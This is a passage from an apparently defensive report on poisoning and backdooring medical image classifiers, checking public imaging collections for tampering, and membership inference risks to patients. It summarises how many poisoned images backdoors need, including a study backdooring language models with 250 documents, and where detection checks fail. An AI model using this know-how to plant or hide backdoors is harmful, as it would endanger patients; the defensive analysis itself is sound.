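They report that accuracy on clean images didn't suffer, and in five of the six chest X-ray tests it fell by less than two percentage points or rose. But in the sixth, which used MIMIC-CXR images with a model called MedCLIP, it fell from 58.5% to 47.2%, a drop that a careful hospital should notice.

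This attacker has more power than somebody who tampers with a public collection. Hanif and colleagues assume a dishonest contractor who trains the prompt for a hospital and can therefore adjust the trigger and the prompt to suit each other. They also tested an attack closer to tampering with a collection, retraining the whole model on images with a simple patch. That attack succeeded only 52–95% of the time on the chest X-rays, so control over the training probably explains part of their result.

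A poisoned prompt can also work on a model other than the one it was made for. When Khan and colleagues moved prompts and triggers between the same four models, some backdoors carried over in only one direction, and the results depended on the dataset. They could weaken a backdoor by training a new prompt on a small set of clean images while pushing it away from the suspect prompt.

Retraining a downloaded model on clean data may not remove a backdoor completely. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network that classified American traffic signs and retrained part of it on clean images of Swedish signs. The retrained network correctly classified 74.9% of ordinary Swedish signs, but only 61.6% of those with the trigger.

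### How many images an attacker needs

An attacker who had to poison 10% of ChestX-ray14 would need to alter 11,212 images. If 250 images were enough, the attacker would need to alter 0.22% of the dataset. An employee who slipped ten altered images a week into a hospital's contribution would need about six months to add 250, and over 21 years to add 11,212. The number matters less if the attacker offers an altered copy of the whole collection for download, because they can then change as many images as they like without anyone noticing until later.

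Abtahi (2026) argues in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a medical AI system regardless of the size of its training set, typically with a success rate of at least 60%. The paper combines a review of 41 security studies with hypothetical attacks, including one with about 250 poisoned images among a million.

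The studies Abtahi cites don't establish this for medical images. For convolutional networks, a standard type of image classifier, Abtahi gives a range of 100 to 500 samples and cites the 2019 journal version of *BadNets*. The 2017 version tested handwritten digits and traffic signs, and reports that poisoning 10% of the digits was enough. For vision transformers, a newer type, Abtahi gives 200 to 400 samples and cites a 2018 paper, published about two years before vision transformers appeared. For the other text-based systems in the same comparison, Abtahi cites studies of language models.

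The claim that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share of the training data comes mainly from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained language models of four sizes, the largest on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, while 100 were not. This is good evidence about language models, but the study did not include image classifiers.

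Abtahi also cites *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020), which did test image classifiers, using everyday photographs. The researchers kept the poisoned share at 1% while changing the size of the training set, and success rates varied with no consistent trend. The percentage alone is therefore a poor measure of an attack, but this doesn't mean that a fixed number of images will always work.

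Their results show that an attack using several hundred poisoned images can fail. They tested six attacks that change images only slightly and leave the labels looking correct. When they trained networks from scratch, attacks with 500 poisoned images succeeded 0.7% to 26% of the time on one dataset, and attacks with 250 succeeded 0% to 44% of the time on another. Randomly flipping and cropping the images, as developers often do in ordinary training, reduced one attack's success rate from 92% to 51% and another's from 88% to 19%.

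The best evidence that a small number of poisoned images can be enough comes from face recognition. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) added about 50 poisoned images to a training set of roughly 600,000, and their attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. Their attacker knew nothing about the model or the other training images. But a face recognition system treats each person as a separate class, so 50 images could be a large share of the target's class, while they would be a much smaller share of the normal X-rays in a big chest collection.

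| Training data | Poisoned examples | Share poisoned | Label | Attack success | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 600,000 face photographs | About 50 | 0.008% | False | Over 90% | Chen and colleagues |
| 4,708 small chest X-rays | About 47 | 1% | False | 98.9% | Tamang |
| 50,000 everyday photographs | 500 | 1% | False | 91.7% | Tamang |
| 50,000 everyday photographs | 500 | 1% | Looks correct | 0.7–26% | Schwarzschild and colleagues |

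Attacks seem to work much better when the attacker can supply false labels, though the attacks in the last row also had to work with much fainter changes. Most labels in the big chest collections come from the radiologist's report, so an attacker who can tamper with both the image and the report can usually control the label, while one who can alter only the image has a harder task.

The number of poisoned images may matter more than their share, because a model trains on each of 250 poisoned images once in every pass through the data, however many clean images there are. With batches of 16, a poisoned image would appear in about one batch in 28 for a collection the size of ChestX-ray14, and one in 250 for a collection of a million. The clean batches in between don't contain the trigger, so they do little to train the model to ignore it, but they may still weaken the backdoor by changing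 the weights for other reasons. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly eroded one of their backdoors.

So 250 images with false labels and a consistent trigger could plausibly be enough to put a backdoor into a model trained on ChestX-ray14. To settle the question, researchers would need to keep the number of poisoned medical images fixed while enlarging the dataset, which none of these experiments did.

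### Ordinary errors and accidental cues

Public collections already contain far more than 250 false labels, judging by the radiologist's check of MIMIC-CXR. Models trained on such labels can still work fairly well, because many of the errors aren't tied to anything the model can detect in the image. By the first formula above, 250 randomly reversed labels in ChestX-ray14 would lower a probability of 0.90 to about 0.898. The same number of false labels attached to a trigger might be enough for a backdoor.

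Accidental errors can also follow a pattern. If the labelling software misreads a phrase that one hospital uses for elderly patients, the model will learn the same kind of error as if an attacker had changed those labels. Breaking down the model's errors by patient group can reveal the problem in either case, but won't show whether it was deliberate.

Accidental cues are more like backdoors. Nikulins and colleagues list pen marks, rulers, date stamps and black borders among the features of skin photographs that a model could mistake for signs of disease. These are harmless if they are equally common in benign and malignant images, but otherwise the model may rely on them. Scanner marks can cause the same problem in X-rays. If a hospital examines its sickest patients with a portable machine that leaves a mark in the corner of the image, a model could learn that the mark means pneumonia. It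 would then raise false alarms about healthy patients examined with that machine.

A test at another hospital has a good chance of exposing an accidental cue such as a pen mark, because the mark will be missing there or will appear on different patients. The test is unlikely to expose a deliberate backdoor, since an attacker can choose a trigger that doesn't appear in ordinary images at any hospital. An attacker who discovers an accidental cue can also use it as a trigger without poisoning any data. For example, if a model associates pen marks with cancer, anyone can change its answer by drawing one.

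### Real cases

Researchers ran all of these experiments on their own copies of the data. Abtahi describes the paper's eight attack scenarios as "threat modeling projections, not documented incidents", and bases the estimates of detection time on expert judgement. None of this evidence shows that anyone has maliciously poisoned a public medical image collection.

An absence of reported cases wouldn't prove much, because a successful attack could easily go unnoticed or pass for a labelling mistake.

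The clearest motive for a backdoor is fraud. Nikulins and colleagues suggest that someone could use one to make a healthy person appear ill and deceive an insurer. This would work only if the insurer relied on a model trained on the poisoned data and the fraudster could get the trigger into the scan. Targeted false labels require no access to later scans, so they may suit an attacker who only wants to cause harm. They are easier to catch than backdoors, however, by checking accuracy for each group of patients.

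## Checking a public collection before training on it

A developer who downloads a public collection usually can't tell who has handled the files since they left the scanner. It makes sense to check the collection's history first, then the files and labels, and finally a model trained on them. Even together, these checks could miss a few hundred well-made poisoned images in a collection of 100,000.

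### Where changes can enter

Tampering can begin inside the hospital. *CT-GAN* (2019) describes a test in which researchers, with a hospital's permission, attached a small device to a CT scanner's network connection in 30 seconds. They could then intercept its scans, which the hospital sent without effective encryption. A scan altered at that point would go through de-identification and publication like any other.

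Outside annotators can change the labels without changing the images. Developers who merge collections may drop some labels or match them up wrongly. A publisher may also correct labels in a later version while old copies stay in circulation. The website of LIDC-IDRI, a public collection of lung CT scans, marks errors and updated labels in red type, but this doesn't help people who downloaded the scans from another site.

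Copies uploaded by users are especially hard to track. Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues (*Copycats*, 2024) looked for copies of the ISIC skin photographs, which come from contests held between 2016 and 2020. The official site had 38 GB of data. In May 2024, the data-sharing site Kaggle had 640 related datasets totalling 2.35 TB, about 60 times as much, and Hugging Face had another 27. Some contained cropped photographs or extra annotations. Several heavily downloaded copies listed no original source or licence.

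Other copies were mislabelled or mixed up. A Kaggle dataset called "ACDC lung" contained heart scans, probably because a heart collection and a lung collection have similar acronyms. One copy of another skin collection included ISIC photographs. Hugging Face had a copy of MIMIC-CXR with no documentation, although Johnson and colleagues make users agree not to share the data. Kaggle gives each dataset a "usability" score, but even datasets that scored 100% had problems. A description of the source could be as vague as "uses internet sources".

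Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues report no malicious copies, but an altered copy would be easy to overlook among 640, especially if nobody expects the copies to match.

Copies of public collections often keep only the images and disease labels. Without patient IDs, a developer can't easily keep one person's images from ending up in both the training and test sets. Only six of ten popular medical collections clearly gave a patient ID for each case, even in their original releases.

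### Collections made of web links

Some large datasets of everyday images, such as LAION-5B, supply only web addresses and captions, so each user downloads the images from the original websites. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, pointed out that when a website's domain name expires, anyone can buy it and put different images at the old addresses. They studied ten such datasets and found that $1,000 would buy control of 0.02% to 0.79% of the images in each. For two of the datasets, $60 could have poisoned 0.01% of the images.

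The buyer can't change the captions, but can pick addresses with suitable captions and supply images that don't match them. This has the same effect as adding false labels, which generally make a backdoor easier to create.

Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of the ten datasets and recommended integrity checks, which six of the datasets have since adopted. They also updated the most popular download tool to support these checks. They knew of no real attack of this kind. The big chest X-ray collections are less exposed because their publishers supply the images themselves, but a medical dataset assembled from web links would have the same weakness.

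### The order of the checks

Developers should run the cheapest checks first, to avoid paying a radiologist to review a copy that those checks would show needs replacing.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Official source and version | Altered copies, outdated labels | Changes made before publication |
| Cryptographic hashes | Files changed since the publisher hashed them | Changes made before hashing |
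| Duplicates and patient overlap | Repeated images, conflicting labels, inflated test results | Altered images that appear only once |
| File and image quality | Damaged files, wrong body parts, crude fakes | Realistic fakes, false labels |
| Label review by a radiologist | False labels and visible marks in the sample | Rare changes, faint triggers |
| Outliers in embeddings | Groups of images that a model processes unusually | Groups that are very small or make up half of a class |
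| Search for a trigger in a trained model | Small triggers that work on most images | Triggers spread across the whole image |
| Test on independent hospital data | Accidental cues, errors affecting one patient group | Backdoors whose trigger isn't in the test images |

The developer should download the collection from the publisher's own site and record the version. Jiménez-Sánchez (2025) describes a public website that links medical imaging datasets to later research about them. This website may help developers find known faults.

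### What a matching hash proves

If the publisher lists a cryptographic hash for every file, the developer can check for alterations by calculating the hashes of the downloaded files and comparing them with the list. A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters calculated from the whole file. Changing a single pixel produces a different hash, and with a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make an altered file with the same hash as the original.

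Comparing a downloaded file's hash with the publisher's list shows only whether the file has changed since it was hashed. If a hospital employee alters an X-ray before the publisher hashes the collection, unmodified downloads will contain the altered X-ray and still match the list. The list should also come from the publisher's own site, because someone offering an altered copy can easily supply new hashes that match it.

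A hash mismatch doesn't prove tampering, because converting a DICOM file to PNG, resizing an image or recompressing it also changes the hash. A developer who needs converted images can check the original files before converting them.

Digital signatures made by the scanner would protect images from the moment of capture. The DICOM standard allows them, but *CT-GAN* reported in 2019 that its researchers hadn't seen any hospital image archive use them. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI*, a 2026 press release from the Radiological Society of North America, still recommends adding signatures at capture.

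### Duplicates, image quality and generated scans

Hashes also reveal exact duplicates within a collection, while embeddings can help find cropped or resized copies. If two copies of an image have different labels, at least one label is probably wrong. Checking for duplicates matters most in merged collections. The ISIC contests reused some photographs from year to year, so a developer who trains a model on one year's data and tests it on another's may be testing it on some of its training images. Where patient numbers are missing, a patient-matching network can help find overlap between training and test data.

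Software can then look for damaged files, unusable images and scans of the wrong body part. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (Selby, González Solares and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of such tools, developed and tested with data from 39 centres in seven countries. That variety matters because a check tuned to one hospital can fail badly at another.

In *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence*, Shahriyar, Sehili and colleagues (2026) tried to keep AI-generated chest X-rays out of a collection by using one model to judge image quality and another to judge whether the image was generated. Only 152 of 5,000 generated X-rays passed both checks, even though the second model hadn't trained on images from that generator. But the checks also rejected 29% of genuine X-rays from the NIH collection. The quality check passed 83% of standard images but only 48% of those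 from portable machines, so a developer who relied on it could exclude images of many of the sickest patients.

The detector for generated images flagged 4.8% of genuine NIH X-rays but 59% of genuine X-rays from an Indiana collection. Saving the NIH images as moderately compressed JPEGs raised their false alarm rate to 82%. A developer can reset the threshold for each source, but this requires known genuine images from that source.

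### How much a radiologist's review can find

Suppose 250 of 100,000 images are altered and radiologists review 1,000 at random. The sample will contain 2.5 altered images on average. The chance that it contains none is about

(1 − 0.0025)^1,000 ≈ 8%

This is the chance of missing the problem entirely if the reviewers recognise every altered image they see. If they recognise only a share d, the chance rises to

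(1 − 0.0025d)^1,000

The evidence on altered CT scans suggests that d can be low. In *CT-GAN*, researchers used AI to add lung tumours to some scans and remove them from others. Three radiologists and an AI screening program then looked for cancer in 80 scans. The radiologists didn't know that anyone had tampered with the scans. The added tumours fooled the readers 99.2% of the time on average, and the removals 95.8%.

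The researchers then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans. Added tumours still fooled them 70% of the time and removals 90%. Assuming that reviewers of a public collection would do equally well gives these results:

| What the reviewers face | Share of altered images recognised | Chance that reviewing 1,000 images finds none | Images to review for a 95% chance of finding one |
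|---|---|---|---|
| Alterations they always recognise | 100% | 8% | 1,200 |
| Added tumours, after a warning | 30% | 47% | 4,000 |
| Removed tumours, after a warning | 10% | 78% | 12,000 |

The last two rows are rough estimates because they depend on three people and 20 scans. Cruder alterations are easier to spot. When the researchers pasted tumours into ten scans, one of the radiologists identified all ten as fake, but also called three of ten genuine scans fake.

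Poisoned images with false labels may be easier to catch than scans altered to match their labels. A radiologist who sees pneumonia in an image labelled "normal" can report the error without noticing the trigger, although two or three such errors in a sample of 1,000 would hardly stand out among the accidental ones. If an attacker has removed a tumour and the label says "no tumour", the label fits the image. To detect the change, somebody at the hospital would have to compare the image with the original scan or the patient's other records.

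Reviewers do better with X-rays that are entirely AI-generated, but not well enough to rely on one person. In the study RSNA describes, 17 radiologists looked at real and generated X-rays. Only 41% noticed the generated ones without prompting, and after a warning their average accuracy was 75%. In *Eyes Tell the Truth* (2025), radiologists correctly identified 74% of generated X-rays and 86% of real ones. Voting as a group raised their accuracy to 96.7%.

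Group review is expensive, and false alarms are a serious problem when altered images are rare. In a sample of 1,000, a radiologist who misjudges 14% of real images would wrongly flag about 140 and find at most two or three altered ones. A random review is therefore better for estimating the overall error rate than for ruling out poisoning. Some of the radiologists' time would be better spent on suspicious images, such as those whose labels differ from the predictions of a model trained on another collection.

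### Finding poisoned images by their embeddings

A method called spectral signatures looks for poisoned images that a model handles differently from the rest of their class. The developer first trains a trial model on the suspect collection, then takes all the images with one label, such as "normal", and records the model's embedding of each. The score for image i is

sᵢ = ((aᵢ − ā) · v)²

where aᵢ is its embedding, ā is the average embedding for that label, and v is the direction in which the embeddings vary most. The images with the highest scores are the most suspicious.

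An X-ray labelled "normal" because it looks healthy should have a different embedding from a pneumonia X-ray that the model classifies as "normal" because of a trigger. If the two groups form tight clumps a distance D apart, and a share ε of the images is poisoned, the average lies εD from the clean clump and (1 − ε)D from the poisoned one. If v points from one clump to the other, clean images score ε²D² and poisoned ones score (1 − ε)²D². Poisoned images therefore score 576 times as high as clean ones when 4% of the images are poisoned, about 7 times as high at 28%, and the same at 50%.

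Tamang tested this method on small chest X-rays and everyday photographs poisoned with a simple patch. Tamang also tried activation clustering, which splits the embeddings for each label into two groups and flags the smaller one if it contains no more than 35% of them.

| Images | Share of all images poisoned | Share of the target class poisoned | AUC of spectral signatures | Poisoned images found by clustering |
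|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1% | 4% | 0.986 | 99.6% |
| Chest X-rays | 5% | 16% | 0.940 | 99.8% |
| Chest X-rays | 10% | 28% | 0.894 | 99.5% |
| Everyday photographs | 1% | 9% | 0.934 | 91.6% |
| Everyday photographs | 5% | 33% | 0.811 | 96.0% |
| Everyday photographs | 10% | 50% | 0.545 | 0% |

The falling AUC understates how well spectral signatures did on the X-rays. Tamang converted the scores to percentiles within each class, so some clean images from the other class always rank near the top. At the 10% poisoning rate, even ranking every poisoned image above every clean one in its class would give an AUC of only about 0.90.

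Both methods failed on the most heavily poisoned photographs, although the backdoor worked 97% of the time. Tamang suggests that clustering flagged nothing because of the 35% limit, but does not explain why spectral signatures failed. Half of the target class was poisoned, so the likely reason is the one shown in the example with two clumps.

Large medical collections pose the opposite problem. If 250 images in a class of 60,000 are poisoned, ε is only about 0.4%, and the gap between the clumps adds just ε(1 − ε)D², or about 0.004D², to the variation among embeddings. Ordinary differences, such as those between portable and fixed X-ray machines, could easily add more. Then v would follow the difference between machines, and clean X-rays would get the highest scores. The good results on small X-rays therefore don't show that the method would find 250 poisoned images in ChestX-ray14.

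False alarms are another reason not to delete flagged images automatically. In two of five runs on clean everyday photographs, clustering flagged 3% or more of the images. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) describes a version of spectral signatures that removes the top-scoring 15% of images in each class. This version worked well on one set of everyday photographs but failed on traffic signs. In a medical collection, the removed images might include many from patients with unusual anatomy or rare diseases.

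### Searching a trained model for a trigger

Neural Cleanse inspects the trained model instead of the training images. For each diagnosis t, it looks for the smallest change that makes the model give that diagnosis for every image. A typical version minimises

Σ loss(f((1 − m)x + mΔ), t) + λ|m|

Here f is the model, x is an image and Δ is a replacement pattern. The mask m sets how much of each pixel the pattern replaces, |m| is the total size of the mask, and λ controls how strongly the search favours small masks. The developer can run this search on a downloaded model using a set of clean images, without the model's training data.

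*Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (2020) explains that the method assumes a backdoored model needs a smaller change than a clean one. It compares the mask sizes using the median absolute deviation, the typical distance from the median. Suppose the masks for seven diagnoses measure 15, 88, 94, 97, 100, 103 and 109. The median is 97 and the median absolute deviation is 6. The first diagnosis deserves investigation because its mask is nearly 14 deviations below the median, while no other mask is more than two away.

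This assumption is less reliable for medical images because a small change can legitimately alter a diagnosis. For example, a good model should report a nodule if one is painted onto a healthy lung. A model that answers only "pneumonia" or "normal" yields two masks, too few to tell which is unusual. A trigger that slightly distorts the whole scan may not produce a small mask.

Published results for Neural Cleanse on medical images are hard to find, so a clean result should carry little weight. Tamang also cites a 2022 attack on skin, kidney and endoscopy images that was designed to get past existing defences.

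### Testing at an independent hospital

The final check is to test the model on physician-labelled images from a hospital that contributed nothing to the training set, either directly or through a merged collection. Separate results for each patient group and scanner can expose accidental cues and targeted false labels, but probably not a backdoor.

Abtahi proposes comparing the model with older versions and other companies' models, and having radiologists review cases where they disagree. This could expose a backdoor when someone triggers it, because a model without the backdoor would probably still recognise the disease. The comparison wouldn't help if all the models had trained on the same poisoned collection. The proposal is untested, and its costs are unknown.

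### When privacy removes the evidence

Protecting patients' privacy can make tampering harder to trace. If 250 altered images came from one scanner in one month, a developer could find the pattern by sorting the files by scanner and date. Once the publisher removes or changes those details, the images may look unrelated. De-identification can also invalidate a scanner's digital signature if the signature covers the patient's name. The publisher would then have to check the signature before removing the name and add its own signature to the cleaned file.

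Abtahi argues that HIPAA and the GDPR leave room for hospitals to search across patients' records for suspicious patterns as a security measure, but that most institutions avoid doing this on a large scale because they worry about breaking the rules.

A publisher could keep a private record of each file's hospital, scanner, date and handlers, and give users only a batch code. Developers could then report that suspicious images share a batch, and the publisher could investigate. The codes would carry some privacy risk, because anyone who worked out where one patient was scanned would also know where everyone else in the batch was scanned.

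Shahriyar and colleagues suggest recording whether evidence for an image's claimed origin is verified, unsupported or unknown. In a demonstration with eight X-rays, they removed this record while moving files between collections. An import program that did not check hashes treated the files as trusted, while one that did marked their origin as unknown. Developers can likewise mark the origin of a community copy as unknown if it arrives without its history.

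## Testing whether a model reveals who was in its training data

Membership inference, which uses a model's outputs to identify whose data it was trained on, works poorly for most patients but very well for a few. The average success rate is therefore a poor measure of any one patient's risk. Training on a patient's scans can also harm them without an attacker, because the model may then misjudge their new scans.

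### When membership is worth hiding

An attacker who discovers that a patient was in the training set learns little if the model was trained on a hospital's general population, but learns the patient's diagnosis if everybody in the set had the same disease. Knolle and colleagues give the example of a model that uses routine blood tests to predict whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. The blood tests may not show that the patient has cancer, but the patient's presence in the training set does. Similarly, discovering that a patient's retinal photograph was used for training could reveal that the patient has HIV if the developer trained the model only on patients from an HIV clinic.

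A model can also reveal things about people who weren't in its training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, point out that if a model links a visible trait to a genetic risk, anyone can apply that link to the whole population. Leaving a patient out of the training set wouldn't protect them from this. Membership inference measures the extra risk a patient takes on by contributing data.

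Membership inference adds little if a developer announces that a model was trained on an entire public collection, because anyone can search the collection directly. It is more useful if the developer used an undisclosed selection of the images or mixed them with private ones. If the images were mixed, the public ones help the attacker by revealing much of the training set.

In *Private and interpretable clinical prediction with quantum-inspired tensor train models*, Pareja Monturiol, Sinnot and colleagues (2026) show how an attacker can use public data to list the groups of patients a model may have been trained on. They attacked LORIS, a simple model on a US government website that predicts how cancer patients will respond to immunotherapy. They trained many models on different combinations of six public groups of patients, then trained another program to recognise which groups a model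 was trained on. The program correctly identified the group of 964 patients used to train LORIS.

The attack still worked when the researchers reconstructed the model's coefficients from the rounded probabilities on the website, so rounding the output gave little protection. The attack also wrongly gave a high probability to a second group, which came from the same original dataset.

LORIS's developers had already disclosed their training data, so this attack revealed nothing secret. It also identified a group rather than a person, which helps an attacker only if they know that somebody belonged to that group. But the group can be small. In another test, the researchers tried to detect whether 35 extra patients had been added to the 964. Using only the models' probabilities, they were right 92% of the time for models averaged over many training runs, as LORIS was, 62% for models from a single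 run, and 54% for small neural networks. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

### How the likelihood-ratio test works

Shokri and colleagues developed an attack that trains imitations of the target model on data the attacker controls. The attacker knows which records each imitation was trained on, so they can learn how a model's output differs between its training records and other records. On a set of Texas hospital discharge records, more than 70% of the attack's guesses about whether a record was in the training data were correct.

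Newer attacks apply a likelihood-ratio test to one record at a time. The attacker trains many reference models on similar data, some with the target's record and some without it, and notes how confident each one is in the correct finding. The next step is to convert each confidence p to a logit,

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

which spreads out values near 0 and 1, so that the results from many models roughly follow a bell curve. There is one curve for models trained on the record, with mean μ_in and standard deviation σ_in, and another for models trained without it, with mean μ_out and standard deviation σ_out. The attacker then queries the target model once, converts its confidence to a logit s, and calculates

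ratio = N(s; μ_in, σ_in²) / N(s; μ_out, σ_out²)

where N is the height of each curve at s. A ratio above 1 is evidence that the record was in the training set.

A defender wants to know how well this could work for each record. Knolle and colleagues calculate this from the same two curves:

AUC = Φ((μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ_in² + σ_out²))

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The AUC is the chance that a model trained on the record is more confident about it than a model trained without it.

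Maria and John are invented patients. Maria has a rare condition, and models trained on her X-ray give that condition a mean logit of 3.0 (about 95% confidence), compared with 1.0 (73%) for models trained without the X-ray. John's X-ray is ordinary, and his mean logits are 1.1 (75%) with it and 1.0 (73%) without it. All the standard deviations are 0.8, so Maria's AUC is Φ(2.0 / 1.13), or 0.96, and John's is Φ(0.1 / 1.13), or 0.54.

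How sure an attacker can be that Maria's X-ray was in the training data depends on the likelihood ratio for her X-ray and on the attacker's prior estimate, so an AUC of 0.96 doesn't mean the attacker can be 96% sure. If the target model's logit for her X-ray is 3.0, the likelihood ratio is about 23. An attacker who had thought her membership 50% likely would now be 96% sure, but one who had thought it 1% likely would be only 19% sure. For John, a logit of 1.1 gives a ratio of 1.01, which barely changes the attacker's estimate.

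Suppose that one patient in 100 is like Maria and the rest are like John. The average AUC is 0.54, the same to two decimal places as if every patient were like John. A hospital that looked only at the average would conclude that the model was safe to release, and releasing it would put Maria at risk. Moritz Knolle says in Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought* that "privacy that only works on average has little meaning."

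### Measuring the risk for each patient

Knolle and colleagues used this formula to audit models trained on seven datasets. Two of them, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, contained chest X-rays, and the others contained mammograms, skin photographs, retinal images, electrocardiograms and emergency department records. For each dataset, they trained 200 small models, each on a random half of the patients, so each patient was in the training data of about 100 models and absent from the rest.

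They scored each patient by the highest AUC among that patient's records, because an attacker needs to link only one record to the training set. They also kept all of a patient's records together when they split the data. In early experiments, they split records individually, which made patients with several similar scans look safer than they were. A model trained without one of those scans could still have been trained on another that was nearly identical.

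In every dataset, a small number of patients were highly exposed, and for some patients the attack was almost perfect, even though the pooled results for all records were close to guessing. The researchers took standard precautions against overfitting and their models were nearly as accurate as published ones, so careless training doesn't explain the exposure.

The number of exposed patients rose steeply with larger models. The researchers counted the skin photographs with an AUC of at least 0.95:

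| Model | Image size in pixels | Photographs with an AUC of 0.95 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 64 × 64 | None |
| Larger convolutional network | 64 × 64 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Vision transformer | 64 × 64 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Same vision transformer | 128 × 128 | 1 in 10 |

Knolle and colleagues attribute this trend to the models' growing capacity. But the last two rows show the same type of transformer, so the final hundredfold jump seems to come from the larger images. The researchers also reused training settings chosen for a small model, which may have made the larger ones memorise more than necessary. The collection has only 16,523 photographs, so "1 in 10,000" means one or two of them.

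The trend was similar but weaker for CheXpert, where the transformers were also worse at diagnosis than the convolutional networks. A hospital would therefore have no reason to accept the extra risk.

Some memorisation may be unavoidable in an accurate model. If only one training image shows a rare disease, the model can't learn what such images have in common and has to rely on that one example. Knolle and colleagues cite this argument from theoretical work and conclude that a trade-off between privacy and accuracy is inevitable, particularly for rare diseases. They recommend checking whether the extra accuracy of a larger model is needed.

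### Which patients are most exposed

If unusual patients are easier to detect, small groups should be at greater risk. To test this, Knolle and colleagues compared the 1% of records with the highest AUCs in a dataset to the full dataset.

| Dataset | Group | Frequency among the top 1%, relative to the whole dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | Findings suspicious for cancer | 12.8 times |
| Mammograms | Extremely dense breasts | 8.6 times |
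| Emergency records | Patients with Medicaid, US public insurance for people on low incomes | 2.3 times |
| Mammograms | Almost entirely fatty breasts | 1.9 times |
| Mammograms | Benign findings | 1.6 times |
| Emergency records | Black patients | 1.3 times |
| Emergency records | Patients with cancer | 1.2 times |

The researchers had trained the mammogram models to predict breast density and gave them no tumour labels. A developer who looked only at the training labels would therefore have had no reason to check suspicious mammograms as a group.

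Most of the heavily over-represented groups made up less than 20% of their dataset, but over-representation correlated only weakly to moderately with group size, so other factors must matter too. The table also compares rankings rather than absolute risks. Every dataset has a top 1%, even one where the most exposed patients are fairly safe, so a hospital needs to know the AUCs in each group as well as each group's share of the top 1%.

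### Attacking two public chest X-ray models

Training hundreds of reference models is too much work for most attackers, so Knolle and colleagues also tried an attack that runs on an ordinary computer. They tested it on two models from TorchXRayVision, a free software library, one trained on CheXpert and the other on MIMIC-CXR. They didn't have to train anything because their only reference model was the ready-made PadChest model. They used 500 other scans to judge whether the gap between the target model's confidence and the reference model's was unusual.

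The test used 25,000 images each from CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. For the CheXpert model, the CheXpert images counted as members of the training data and the MIMIC-CXR images as non-members. For the MIMIC-CXR model, the roles were swapped. The attack reached an AUC of 0.61 on the CheXpert model and 0.65 on the MIMIC-CXR model.

These figures are hard to interpret because the members and non-members came from different hospitals. A model trained at Stanford may be more confident about any Stanford X-ray, including those of patients it wasn't trained on, so the attack may partly have been recognising the hospital. The researchers argue that a real attacker would face the same kind of difference, which is true for someone sorting scans from different hospitals. But an attacker who wants to know whether a particular Stanford patient was in the training set gains nothing from recognising Stanford.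 The test would have been more informative if the non-members had been Stanford patients left out of training.

The experiments with 200 models avoid this problem because they compare models trained with and without the same record. However, the researchers shrank most images to 64 × 64 pixels, far smaller than a radiologist would use. The results for skin photographs suggest that larger images could expose more patients, but a figure for full-size X-rays can't be calculated from these experiments.

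The attacker also needs the target's record. Knolle and colleagues relaxed this requirement only for the two datasets without images. Some emergency patients remained highly exposed when the attacker knew just their age, sex, main complaints and vital signs, and so did some heart patients when the attacker had only one of the electrocardiogram's 12 signals. It isn't clear how much an attacker could do with a cropped or low-quality copy of a scan.

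### How far to trust these tests

Rezaei and Liu (2022) criticize membership tests in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, using a hypothetical court case. An investigator uses such a test to show that a company trained a model on private images. The company responds by finding similar images that it certainly didn't use, and the test flags many of those as training data too.

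Rezaei and Liu tested attacks that guess whether an image was in a model's training data, using models trained on everyday photographs. One likelihood-ratio attack wrongly flagged 0.034% of ordinary outside images as training images, but about 1.1% of close look-alikes. Another attack's false alarm rate rose more than 1,800-fold on look-alikes. Rezaei and Liu conclude that these attacks can detect that a model has memorised a certain kind of image, but can't reliably identify which image it was trained on. Their models were badly overfitted, so the exact numbers may not carry over to a well-trained medical model. The model in this example classified 97% of its training images correctly, but only 58% of others.

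This is a good reason not to treat a positive result as proof that a developer used a particular scan. It is less reassuring for patients, because the closest look-alike of a patient's X-ray is often another X-ray of the same patient, and an attacker who confuses the two has still found the right person. The risk of a false accusation is higher when two people share a rare feature, such as an unusual implant.

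A second criticism is that the AUCs can be too high. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that drawing every training set from one fixed pool makes patients look more exposed than they are. If each model is trained on half of the pool, any two models share many images and behave more alike than models trained on separate samples would. This makes the two bell curves too narrow, so they overlap too little.

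A simple correction multiplies the value inside Φ by √(1 − k), where k is the share of the pool that each model uses. With k at one half, Maria's AUC falls from 0.96 to 0.89. The correction worked well on a set of tissue images but overcorrected on a table of income data, because some of the variation between models comes from random choices in training and needs no correction. Knolle and colleagues also drew half of the patients for each model, so a patient with a reported AUC of 0.95 might have a true AUC as low as 0.88. That patient would still be far from safe, but fewer patients may have near-perfect AUCs than they reported.

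Other researchers think that random training sets can hide risk. A patient with a rare disease may stand out in one training set but blend into another that includes similar patients. A hospital releases only one model and wants to know who stands out in that model's training set. Guépin, Krco and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in the Averages*, therefore kept the training set fixed except for the target record, and varied only the random starting weights. In a test with everyday photographs, 40% of the images with an AUC above 0.8 under this method had an AUC of 0.8 or less with random training sets.

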